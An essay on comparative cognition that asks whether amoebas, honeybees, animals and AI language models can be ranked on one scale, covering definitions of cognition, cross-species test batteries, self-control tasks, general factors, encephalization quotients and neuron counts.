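# Comparing cognition across organisms and AI systems, and why single rankings break down

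## What would a ranking of minds have to show?

Comparative cognition is the study of how different species take in information, store it and use it to guide what they do. Most of the research concerns animals, but some biologists ask the same questions about single cells, and a growing number of researchers ask them about AI systems. The wish to cover everything from microbes to people goes back at least to *The Animal Mind*, a 1908 textbook that begins with the amoeba. In *The cognitive cell*, a review of bacterial behaviour, Lyon (2015) quotes a half-joking remark by the philosopher Karl Popper about how problem-solving evolved: "from the amoeba to Einstein is just one step". If that is right, it seems natural to ask how high each creature ranks, and where a computer program would go.

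Amoebas, honeybees and language models all solve problems. An amoeba has no neurons, but it finds food by crawling up a chemical gradient, towards the stronger signal. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) traces its sensing and steering to the protein scaffolding inside the cell, which can rearrange itself quickly. A honeybee forages far from its hive and then flies home. A language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, proves theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how often prime numbers occur. He found it working with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a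 language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Most people would probably call the model or the bee the most intelligent of the three, and hardly anyone would pick the amoeba. That answer is harder to interpret, because nobody can test an amoeba on proving theorems or the model on flying back to a hive.

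### Two definitions of cognition

It isn't obvious that all three belong in the comparison. A common starting point is the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition, which the encyclopedia entry *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts. It counts as cognition whatever mechanisms animals use to take in information about their surroundings, work on it, keep it and put it to use. Only the word "animals" excludes microbes. Lyon applies the definition to bacteria and adds a purpose. For Lyon, cognition is the mechanisms an organism uses to become familiar with its surroundings, value them and interact with them to meet "existential goals", the most basic of which are survival, growth and reproduction.

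Words for particular abilities also have broad and narrow senses. In Lyon's broad biological sense, memory is keeping information about a state of affairs for any length of time, however short, and learning is any change in behaviour that comes from experience. In the narrow sense, which takes humans as the model, a memory has to outlast the stimulus and become independent of it, and learning means conditioning or a change in the rules that govern behaviour. Problem solving can broadly mean selecting a behaviour when many things matter and much is uncertain, or narrowly mean rational decision-making and abstract thought.

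By Lyon's definition, the amoeba and the bee have cognition but the language model does not. The model does well on several of the narrow, human entries (abstract thought, communication in symbols with a syntax), but it is not an organism and has no goals of survival or reproduction. It would qualify if the definition dropped the requirement about goals. Solé and colleagues treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and they include artificial agents. "The broad definition" is therefore a family of definitions that differ on whether to include the kind of system people now most want to compare.

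The philosopher Fred Adams defended a much stricter view in 2018, which Sims describes in detail and argues against in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. For Adams, cognition requires internal representations with the kind of meaning that concepts have, so they can be true or false. Sims gives the example of smoke, which indicates fire but isn't false when there is no fire, as a belief that there is a fire would be. Adams's own example is a warming room. A person who senses the rising temperature also senses the rising average energy of the air molecules, because they are the same thing, but can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. Adams reserves the word "cognition" for processing that reaches the level of thoughts, which, unlike sensory signals, present the world under a description. On this view, plants and bacteria process information and respond to it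 in hardwired ways, and Ortin notes in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams compares plants to garage doors.

The amoeba fails this test for the same reason that bacteria do. The bee is harder to classify. If an experimenter catches a bee at a feeder, carries it in a closed box to another field and releases it, the bee sets off on the heading that would have taken it home from the feeder. This is some evidence that the bee has an internal state that can be wrong. But Adams also requires concepts, and a signal for the direction of home could be wrong even if the bee has no concept of the hive, so the flight path alone doesn't settle whether the bee qualifies. The model produces sentences that are plainly true or false, but Adams's criterion concerns internal states, and one can doubt whether the model's internal states mean anything apart from the people who read its output. The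 model still has a better claim than the amoeba. Adams's definition therefore excludes the amoeba and leaves the model as at least a candidate, which is nearly the reverse of Lyon's, which includes the amoeba and excludes the model.

Sims's main objection to Adams is that cognitive scientists don't use the word "cognition" so strictly. They study, for example, how a baseball player catches a fly ball by running so that the ball keeps a steady position in view, which requires no concepts. Sims seems right about usage, and this is awkward for Adams, who also appeals to usage. But it doesn't show that a cell has cognition, which remains in dispute. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, compare the search for a single defining mark of cognition to fighting the Hydra, because every answer raises more questions. They add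 that biologists built a productive field around the evolution of "development" without agreeing on what development is. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests that viewing plants as cognitive may be most useful for guiding research on specific abilities and their causes, rather than for deciding whether plants truly have cognition.

Someone who wants to rank minds can also leave the label undefined, since neither definition would produce a ranking. But they must specify which abilities the ranking covers.

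### Performance, ability and intelligence

Performance is what a system does on a given test. Ability, or competence, is the underlying capacity the tester wants to learn about. Intelligence usually means something broader, either a summary of many abilities or one general capacity behind them. Inferring ability from performance and inferring intelligence from ability each require separate evidence.

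Crows show why it is difficult to infer ability from performance. They drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or, as *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out, dropping nuts from a height may be a habit that evolved, possibly before there were cars. Because the performance is the same either way, researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing how crows behave when a car approaches and when the road is empty, while controlling for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree.

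Tests can also miss abilities. Captive great apes develop ways of solving problems and communicating, such as pointing, that researchers do not find in wild members of the same species, so an ape that fails in one setting might succeed in another. Crude scoring can hide abilities as well. Experimenters often reduce the movement of the bacterium *E. coli* to two behaviours, "run" and "tumble", and then average over a population. Lyon compares this to a study of human beings that recorded only walking and standing.

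With AI systems, it can also be unclear whose performance a result reflects. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the Riemann proof as Alpöge's, "found with" Claude, which makes it the joint work of a mathematician and a model. Credit is easier to assign for a result from December 2026 on the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself. Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the counterexample that settles the problem; the company's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The formal version passed three separate proof checkers, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The result is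 strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it may not be evidence of intelligence in the wider sense. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of skill doesn't carry far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Williams also takes seriously the opposite reading, that the proof is a sign of approaching superintelligence, and the proof alone isn't enough to show which reading is right.

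Ranking the processes behind the behaviour instead, with reflexes at the bottom and reasoning at the top, needs as much defending as ranking minds. Psychologists who follow Morgan's Canon assume such an order. When two explanations are plausible, they prefer the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" faculties. Many philosophers reject this rule, partly because writers have drawn the line between lower and higher in so many places: between sensing and conceptual reasoning, between stimulus-response mechanisms and conscious thought, between associative learning (picking up links between events) and everything else. Models of associative learning can also now reproduce standard examples of cognition.

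### Kinds of scale, kinds of ranking

If a tester has scores, the comparisons they support depend on the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order matters, so any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, so replacing every score *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is positive, loses no information. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense and the only free choice is the unit (*x* becomes *ax*).

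A ranking needs only an ordinal scale, but averaging ordinal scores across tests can make the ranking depend on which numbers are used to label the results. Suppose one system scores 9 on navigation and 0 on mathematics, and another scores 4 on both. The first system leads, with an average of 4.5 to the second's 4. If the scores are only ordinal, their square roots are equally valid, because taking square roots preserves the order on each test. The first system then has scores of 3 and 0, and the second has 2 and 2, so the second leads with an average of 2 to 1.5, even though neither system's performance has changed.

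Solé and colleagues place brainless organisms and engineered living systems along three axes (spatial, computational and developmental complexity). They state that the positions are relative and that the space "is not metric", so the placement can show that one system lies further along an axis than another, but not how much further.

Rankings also differ in whether they cover every pair of systems. In a complete ranking, one system in any pair is above the other or the two are level. In a partial ranking, some pairs have no order. In both kinds, if A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C.

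Two minds that can't be ranked against each other are not necessarily tied, and a small improvement to one of them can show the difference. If the bee and the model were exactly tied, a bee that navigated slightly better, and was otherwise the same, would have to rank above the model. If that seems absurd, as it probably does, the two were never tied. The better navigator ranks above the ordinary bee, but neither can be ranked against the model.

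### Three conditions

A complete ranking of the amoeba, the bee and the model would have to meet three conditions. The first is that all three can attempt **a common set of tasks**. Otherwise, each system would have a place on its own list, and the lists could not be joined. Lyon mentions a microbiologist's formula for "bacterial IQ", which uses genome size and the share of DNA that codes for signalling proteins. The formula might rank bacteria sensibly, but a language model has no genome, so it would have no score rather than a score of zero.

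Every way of forcing a common task has drawbacks. A tester could describe a chemical gradient to the model in words, but that would mostly test reading. A tester could keep only the tasks that all three systems can attempt, but that would limit the comparison to what the amoeba can do, excluding theorem-proving and most of what made the model seem worth ranking. Solé and colleagues draw separate maps, rather than a single one, for living systems without neurons, for brains and artificial agents, and for combinations of people and AI.

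**A score also has to mean the same thing** for each system. Measurement invariance is the statistical version of this requirement. Without it, a ranking may order systems by something other than the ability in question. For example, the slime mould *Physarum*, a giant single cell, can connect food sources in a maze by short paths. Solé and colleagues argue that it does not compute the short path internally in any representational sense; the solution comes from the combination of its growth and the experimenter's walls. A bee that did equally well might be relying on remembered landmarks, and a language model given a written description of the maze might have been trained on the same maze. If all three got full marks, those marks would reflect three different things. Low marks are also hard to interpret, since a bee that has just eaten may not look for food.

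The last requirement is **a justified rule for combining scores** on different tasks. A ranking doesn't need such a rule when one system does at least as well as the other on everything. In every other case, the order can depend on how much weight somebody chooses to give each ability. Lyon's definition suggests weighting each ability by how much it contributes to staying alive and reproducing. Proving theorems would then count for nothing, and many organisms would score well simply because their abilities fit the places where they live. A company that buys mathematical work would choose nearly opposite weights, and the bee would score close to zero. Each rule is reasonable for somebody's purpose, but a ranking of minds as such would need a reason to put one purpose above the others. Calling one mind "more intelligent" doesn't provide that reason, because the meaning of the phrase depends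 partly on the weights. Without such a reason, the bee and the model can't be ranked, because each is better than the other at something.

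## Can animals be ranked by how they behave?

For centuries the standard answer was yes. The *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, ranked living things on one line from lower to higher. The idea entered Western thought with Aristotle, and biologists abandoned it when they accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. Some psychologists took longer to do so. In 1965 M. E. Bitterman compared several species, from goldfish to monkeys, on learning problems such as serial reversal, in which the rewarded choice keeps switching and the animal may get faster at adjusting. Bitterman labelled their performance "ratlike" or "fishlike", and wrote about what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

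Hodos and Campbell objected in 1969 that no such scale exists. Macphail (1987) sets out their argument in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. Evolution produced a branching tree, and every living species is at the tip of a branch. A goldfish and a rat have a common ancestor, and both lineages have kept evolving since they split, so the goldfish isn't an early version of the rat. Testing one fish, one reptile, one bird and one mammal therefore doesn't trace the steps by which intelligence evolved, because none of the four descends from another.

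Hodos and Campbell showed that a species' place in the tree can't serve as its rank, but species might still be rankable by what they can do, just as a whale and a mouse can be ranked by weight even though both are branch tips. Macphail accepts their criticism and adds that if one species could solve a wider range of problems than another, it would be reasonable to call it more intelligent.

Some psychologists have tried to keep part of the ladder. They use the term anagenesis for progressive improvement in a trait over evolution, which would put even distantly related species at lower or higher grades. Greenberg defends this idea against Campbell and Hodos, along with a modified *scala naturae* made up of "integrative levels". Macphail describes how grades would work if every lineage acquired the same mental devices in the same order, with each device depending on the ones before it. A species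 at a higher grade would then have everything a species at a lower grade had and something more, so nobody would have to weigh one ability against another to rank them. Experiments are needed to determine whether abilities are nested in this way.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail thought there may be nothing to rank. After surveying the research on vertebrates, he concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence, of kind or of degree, among the non-human species. He proposed that psychologists accept the null hypothesis of no difference until someone did. He made an exception for humans, suggesting that they may have the same general intelligence as other vertebrates plus a device for acquiring language.

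Species get different scores, but they also differ in what Bitterman called contextual variables: one species may find the reward less attractive, see the stimuli less well, or have wings when the task requires hands. One of Macphail's examples is the radial maze, which has several arms leading out from a centre. Each arm holds food, so an efficient animal doesn't return to one it has emptied. In 1981 Bond and colleagues reported that pigeons did worse than rats and inferred that pigeons have a poor memory for places they have visited. Macphail suspected the test conditions. In 1985 other researchers made fairly minor changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

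A claim about goldfish had a similar history. Rats that are used to a large reward (256 food pellets) and suddenly get a small one (16) run more slowly than rats that have only ever had the small one, as if disappointed. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 didn't slow down, and Bitterman concluded that fish don't form expectations. His later work showed that goldfish do link two stimuli they have seen together, and he took expectations to consist of this kind of association. Rats don't always show the disappointment effect either. When the reward is sugar solution, the effect appears in their drinking but not in their running speed in a runway.

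Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a more recent case. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and has to choose the circle over a vertical line. If it has learned the idea of "same", it should also succeed with new stimuli, such as red and green. Monkeys do this after training with two stimuli and a single response to the sample, but pigeons trained the same way generally don't. When experimenters trained pigeons with three stimuli and made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, they did as well as monkeys on new stimuli. The changes probably help by making whole displays harder to memorise. Two stimuli allow only four arrangements of sample and choices, while three allow twelve.

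These reversals make the null hypothesis look better than it did in 1987, but they also show why it is so hard to refute. Bitterman's remedy for contextual variables was to vary them systematically. If a species fails when it is slightly hungry, the experimenter tests it again at many levels of hunger, and if it always fails, hunger isn't the explanation. But there is always another possible explanation to test. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, grants that it may be impossible to show that the hypothesis is false, because nobody can be sure that all the conditions suited the species.

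Macphail's rules of evidence also favour equality. He counts only failures as evidence of a difference, so a chimpanzee's success on a task isn't evidence about pigeons until someone has tried hard to train pigeons on a suitable version. The difference disappears if the pigeons succeed, and if they fail, someone can always try another version. Macphail also doesn't count specialised abilities as evidence of a difference in general intelligence. If a songbird and a non-songbird did equally well on an extensive series of laboratory tests, he would conclude that song learning has no bearing on general intelligence, rather than that the songbird is more intelligent.

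Being hard to refute doesn't make a hypothesis true, and calling it "null" doesn't make it the default. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is privileged because of how the experiment and the test work. *Methods in Comparative Cognition* points out that broader claims about animal minds lack this backing and need their own justification. Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence of equality if the tests were bad at finding differences. The first commentators were mostly hostile, and *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) quotes two who called the null hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

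*Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a possible counterexample, a visual sorting task that primates, but not pigeons, solve faster when attending to a single feature gives an advantage. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species, and that some intelligent behaviour requires more than learning associations. Colombo and Scarf take a middle position. They find no differences of kind, but think species differ in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an ability appears. By that measure, monkeys would rank above pigeons on matching. However, the amount of adjustment depends on the starting procedure. One designed around the habits of pigeons might need just as much adjusting before a monkey could master it.

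### The same tests for several species

Many of these disputes arose because different laboratories tested different species in different ways. A better method is to give the same tests to many individuals of several species. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) did this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, testing 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten tasks concerned the physical world: finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding causes, including tool use. The other six were social and covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and following another's gaze or intentions.

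The researchers tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, which would have put the children ahead by about the same margin on every kind of task. Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, with about 68% correct, and orangutans scored about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and both ape species between 33% and 36%. Orangutans therefore stood apart from the other two groups on the physical tasks, and children did on the social ones. The percentages themselves don't mean much, since guessing would succeed half the time on some tasks and never on others.

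The children, chimpanzees and orangutans can be ranked in that order only by averaging across tasks. The children were level with the chimpanzees on one average and ahead on the other, while the chimpanzees were ahead of the orangutans on the first average and level on the second. On individual tasks, the chimpanzees beat the children at tracking a reward when containers changed places, at adding quantities and at using a stick to pull in food. The children beat the chimpanzees at following a reward through hidden movements and at three tasks that required them to judge a cause before acting. Any overall ranking therefore requires a decision about how much each task should count.

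Age matters too. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average, while Herrmann and colleagues deliberately chose children too young for schooling and writing to have affected them. Human adults would surely have done better, so the study is good evidence about how human abilities develop but weaker evidence about where humans rank as a species.

Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and to four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The species' scores have not differed much. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

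Macphail's supporters could welcome these findings, but similar scores on a test battery can mean either that the species are equally able or that the battery is insensitive. The scores alone don't show which. In *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?*, Mercado discusses a survey which concluded that dogs perform much like wolves, hyenas, dolphins, cats and horses. He takes this as a sign that the measurements are too crude, since measurements that don't distinguish dogs from dolphins are unlikely to detect differences between more closely related species.

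### Self-control in 36 species

The largest comparison, by MacLean and colleagues (2014), covered fewer abilities but many more species, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an opening instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food in one place, watches the experimenter move it to another, and has to search in the new place. Great apes scored highest, and species with larger brains tended to do better.

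Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) ran the cylinder task with 5 ravens, 10 jackdaws and 10 New Caledonian crows in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. The table combines their results with those of the ten best species in the original study, except for a jay that scored just below the wolf.

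| Species | Correct on the cylinder task (%) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 |
| Raven | 100 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 |
| Jackdaw | 97 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 |
| Bonobo | 95 |
| Coyote | 95 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3 |

The scores in the upper half of this apparent ranking are very close together. Each animal had ten trials, so the gap between jackdaws and gorillas is about a quarter of a trial per animal. Chimpanzees and ravens both got every trial right, so the test can't separate them. The table also gives no obvious reason to conclude that coyotes are more intelligent than wolves.

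The low scores are also hard to interpret. When Kabadayi and colleagues obtained the trial-by-trial results for the original seven bird species, they found that four, including zebra finches and song sparrows, improved over the trials. Those birds may have been learning what a transparent wall is, whereas the ravens, crows and jackdaws had known transparent surfaces since they were young. Some of the birds that touched the front of the tube nudged it or seemed to be exploring how it was attached, which is different from failing to resist the food. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation: Not Brain but Material Size Matters* later added cats to the top group.

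It is also unclear what a good score measures. Many researchers use the term "self-control" only for giving up a small reward now to get a better one later. Neither task offers that choice, so Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, disputes that the study shows how self-control evolved. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers on tests of this kind and found that the common ones often lack validity and reliability. Nearly a third of the papers used the cylinder task or a variant of it.

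Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed several published datasets and found that the A-not-B and cylinder tasks rank species differently. If both tasks measured one ability, the rankings should be roughly the same. On the A-not-B task, monkeys and apes were the only group to do reliably better than chance. On the cylinder task, the major groups did not differ significantly, and carnivores did at least as well as monkeys and apes. In a separate set of five "inhibition" tasks, the scores fell into two clusters. Dunbar and Shultz think one reflects the ability to hold back for a later benefit, and the other an understanding of physical causes.

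I would be careless to treat every part of this reanalysis as equally secure.

The correlations between tasks are based on only four to seven species, so the analysis would have missed all but the strongest. The claim that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the A-not-B task also depends on a few species of birds and rodents, and Kabadayi and colleagues point out that each animal had only one trial. A narrower, safer conclusion is that a species' rank depends on which of the two tasks the experimenter picks.

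### General factors

The evidence so far suggests that abilities vary independently, but there is also evidence that they are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the statistical dimension that accounts for this tendency is called a general factor. Researchers have looked for a general factor in animals by giving several tests to many members of one species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed this work and judged that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, although they wanted more evidence that the statistical factor represents it. Poirier and colleagues (2020) found weaker support when they reanalysed correlations pooled from many published studies. The average correlation between an animal's scores on different tests was positive but low.

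Even a strong general factor within each species would not rank the species. An animal's score on a test can be written as

*x* = *m* + *λg* + *e*

where *m* is the average for its species on that test, *g* is how far the animal's general ability lies above or below the average for its species, *λ* is how much the test draws on general ability, and *e* is everything else. Correlations within a species depend only on how individuals differ from their species' average, so *m* drops out of the calculation. But a ranking of species is a ranking of the *m*'s.

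A general factor within each of two species gives no reason to rank one species above the other. Suppose that in the first species, a weaker animal scores 70 on memory and 20 on tool use, and a stronger one scores 90 and 40. In the second species, the weaker animal scores 20 on memory and 70 on tool use, and the stronger one scores 40 and 90. Within each species, the animal that is better at one test is better at both, as a general factor predicts. But the first species is far better at memory, and the second is far better at tool use.

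Ranking species requires a factor that appears when species, rather than individuals, are compared. There is some evidence of such a factor among primates. Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published laboratory experiments and found that some groups of primates, especially the great apes, tended to do better across different kinds of task. Reader and colleagues (2011) counted reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation, social learning and deception in dozens of primate species, and found that species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others.

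These findings support a rough order and count against the view that every ability evolves separately, but they have limits. Herrmann and colleagues noted in 2007 that the only meta-analysis of primate experiments then available included no humans and no social tasks, and in their own results the order changed on social tasks. Reports of behaviour cover only what people have seen animals do, which may be less than the animals can do. A factor that summarises differences among primates also does not necessarily apply to crows, whose abilities could vary in different ways.

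### "One cognition" or many

In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) reject the assumption behind the search for a common order, that mental skills come as a package ("one cognition") which humans have in full and other species have to a greater or lesser extent. They discuss chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows. According to *More Than One Cognition*, a summary from their institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, each of these species is highly sophisticated in one domain but poor in others that researchers generally believe to be linked to it. Bräuer and colleagues also list areas in which some animals outperform humans, including navigation, pattern recognition and waiting for a delayed reward. They recommend studying the skills that matter in each species' own way of life, without using humans as the benchmark.

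This is a strong argument against a single scale that puts humans at the top for every ability. It doesn't show that abilities are unrelated, since a species can have uneven abilities and still do better than another on most of them. Mercado also doubts that studying each species' natural skills will explain much. Highly unnatural experiments revealed some of the most surprising abilities, which nobody would have found by watching the animals feed. A chimpanzee called Ai could remember where several numerals had been after seeing them for a fraction of a second, and dolphins performed an echolocation task almost without error, day and night, for more than two weeks.

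Researchers still have no agreed definition of intelligence, the trait they would be ranking. In *NSF Workshop Report*, Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025) summarise a meeting of neuroscientists who work on animals from flies and octopuses to macaques, and leave open whether defining intelligence is useful to neuroscience or only a distraction.

Still, some broad differences are probably real. Humans solve a far wider range of problems than any other animal, which even Macphail accepted. Dunbar and Shultz examined nine tests of mental control across 39 primate species and found that lemurs and their relatives, along with marmosets and tamarins, scored below other monkeys and apes on all but two. The data are patchy, averaging fewer than three tests per species, but one badly designed task is unlikely to explain the pattern. We can therefore say that most monkeys do better than lemurs on tests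 of this kind, but we can't place ravens on the same scale, because the data cover only primates.

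## Can brain size, neuron counts or computing power rank minds?

A researcher can weigh the brains of a raven, a lemur and a whale without deciding which cognitive tests would be fair to all three. Brain mass, neuron counts and calculations per second also have units and a true zero, which most test scores lack. If one of these quantities closely tracked cognitive ability, researchers could use it to compare animals, and perhaps even computers, on a single scale.

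### Brain size and body size

Brain mass alone puts whales and elephants above people. Dividing it by body mass doesn't help much, because small animals come out on top. According to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, the brain makes up about 10% of a shrew's weight and less than 2% of a man's. In the late 1960s Harry Jerison developed a compromise, the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its weight:

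EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. The idea is that a larger body needs more brain for basic tasks such as breathing and movement, and that only the surplus is free for cognition. With this exponent, a mammal eight times as heavy as another is expected to have a brain only four times as heavy.

A 65 kg person's body mass in grams, raised to the power 2/3, is about 1,617. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 194 g. The actual brain weighs about 1,350 g, so the EQ is about 7. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2,684 g brain from a species that averages 6.76 tonnes. The whale's EQ is about 0.6, so its brain counts as smaller than expected even though it is twice as heavy as a human's.

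EQ also depends on traits unrelated to thinking, such as body fat. If the 65 kg person gains 25 kg, their EQ falls from 7 to 5.6 with no change in the brain. Jerison's formula is meant for species rather than individuals, but species also differ in body fat. Whales, for example, carry a lot of blubber.

EQ puts some primate species in the wrong order. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas, although gorillas have greater cognitive ability, according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*. This depends on which tests one counts, since the two were almost level on the cylinder task in the previous section. Deaner and colleagues (2007) checked the problem more systematically by comparing how well eight measures of brain size predicted the general ability scores they had derived from published primate experiments a year earlier. The sizes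 of the whole brain and of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, predicted the scores best, which surprised the researchers, according to Grand Valley State University, where Deaner worked.

Later results mostly agree. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* reports that total brain size predicted performance on memory tests across 41 species, but EQ did not. The relationship grew stronger as the researchers removed species with few tested animals. MacLean and colleagues also found that absolute brain volume best predicted performance in their self-control study.

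EQ may fail because it corrects too much for body size. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the correction from primate species in which males and females differ greatly in size. If the sexes are about equally able, the difference in their brain sizes shows how much extra brain a larger body requires. The resulting exponent is about 0.27, far below Jerison's 2/3. A gorilla weighs roughly 40 times as much as a capuchin and has a brain seven or eight times as heavy. To match the capuchin's score, the gorilla would need a brain nearly 12 times as heavy under Jerison's exponent but only 2.7 times as heavy under the lower one, so the gorilla moves from below the capuchin to above it.

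Not correcting for body size at all causes problems outside primates. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), Deaner calls complete control for body size almost certainly a mistake, but thinks some correction is probably necessary. One of his reasons is that elephants and whales have larger brains than people, yet "it's hard for us to imagine that they are smarter than we are". People may well be smarter, but researchers who reason this way are judging the measure by a ranking they already believe, so the measure can't then provide independent support for that ranking.

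### Counting neurons

Brains of the same mass can contain very different numbers of neurons. In most mammals, neurons become sparser as the cortex gets larger, but this happens much less in primates. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, one of the researchers on the minke whale study, has argued that the number of neurons in the cortex, or in the equivalent part of a bird's brain, is the best anatomical predictor of cognitive ability. The table gives some counts that Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues report, all made with the same method.

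| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 1.7 |

This order puts humans first without correcting for body size. Neuron counts also help explain why ravens and parrots do so well with small brains. Parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), which covered 28 bird species. In *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, Lewis (2016) gives a range of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons for parrots.

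The order depends on leaving out the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. An African elephant has some 250 billion neurons there, about 45 for every one in its cortex, so counting the whole brain would put it far above humans. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons serve the senses and movement rather than cognition. They may be right, but this is another judgement about which parts should count.

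Even a ranking by neurons in the cortex might not put humans first. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales, a species of large dolphin, and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the human number. They concluded that neuron counts can't explain why people have greater cognitive abilities than whales.

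Mortensen and colleagues used stereology, a method of counting cells in small tissue samples and scaling up to the whole volume. They counted about 200 neurons per animal. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues instead ground up half of the minke whale's brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons and counted them in samples of the liquid. They estimated 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, whereas an earlier stereological study of the same species had found 12.8 billion. They attribute the earlier figure to sparse sampling and predict only about 3 billion for the closely related short-finned pilot whale.

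The lower figures seem more likely to me to be right, but the dispute isn't closed.

 

Mixing the tissue removes the risk of sampling an unusually dense patch, and the minke whale's count fits the pattern in related land mammals. But that count comes from one animal, and the pilot whale figure of 3 billion was predicted from brain mass, not counted. Depending on the estimate, the pilot whale ranks either well above humans or below chimpanzees. Even the human total is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts it between 61 and 99 billion for the whole brain.

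Even if counts are accurate, neurons may not be equally useful in different species. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues note that cortical neurons in minke whales have shorter and less branched input fibres than those in giraffes, and may use much of their energy to produce heat. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, add that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a high count doesn't necessarily reflect exceptional ability. They were responding to a debate that began when Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron numbers for *Tyrannosaurus rex* and proposed that it shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Caspar and colleagues also point to small-brained fish with various abilities comparable to those of primates.

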